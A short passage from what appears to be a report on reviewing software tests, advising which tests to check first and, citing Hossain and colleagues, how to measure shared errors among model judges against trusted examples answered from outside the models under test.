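Reading every test may take too long, so reviewers could start with expected results whose only source is the code, and with inputs that have a special rule in the specification. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest measuring model judges' shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on their votes. The answers to those examples must come from outside the group of models under test. Human reviewers also need an outside source, because they may share the author's mistaken belief.
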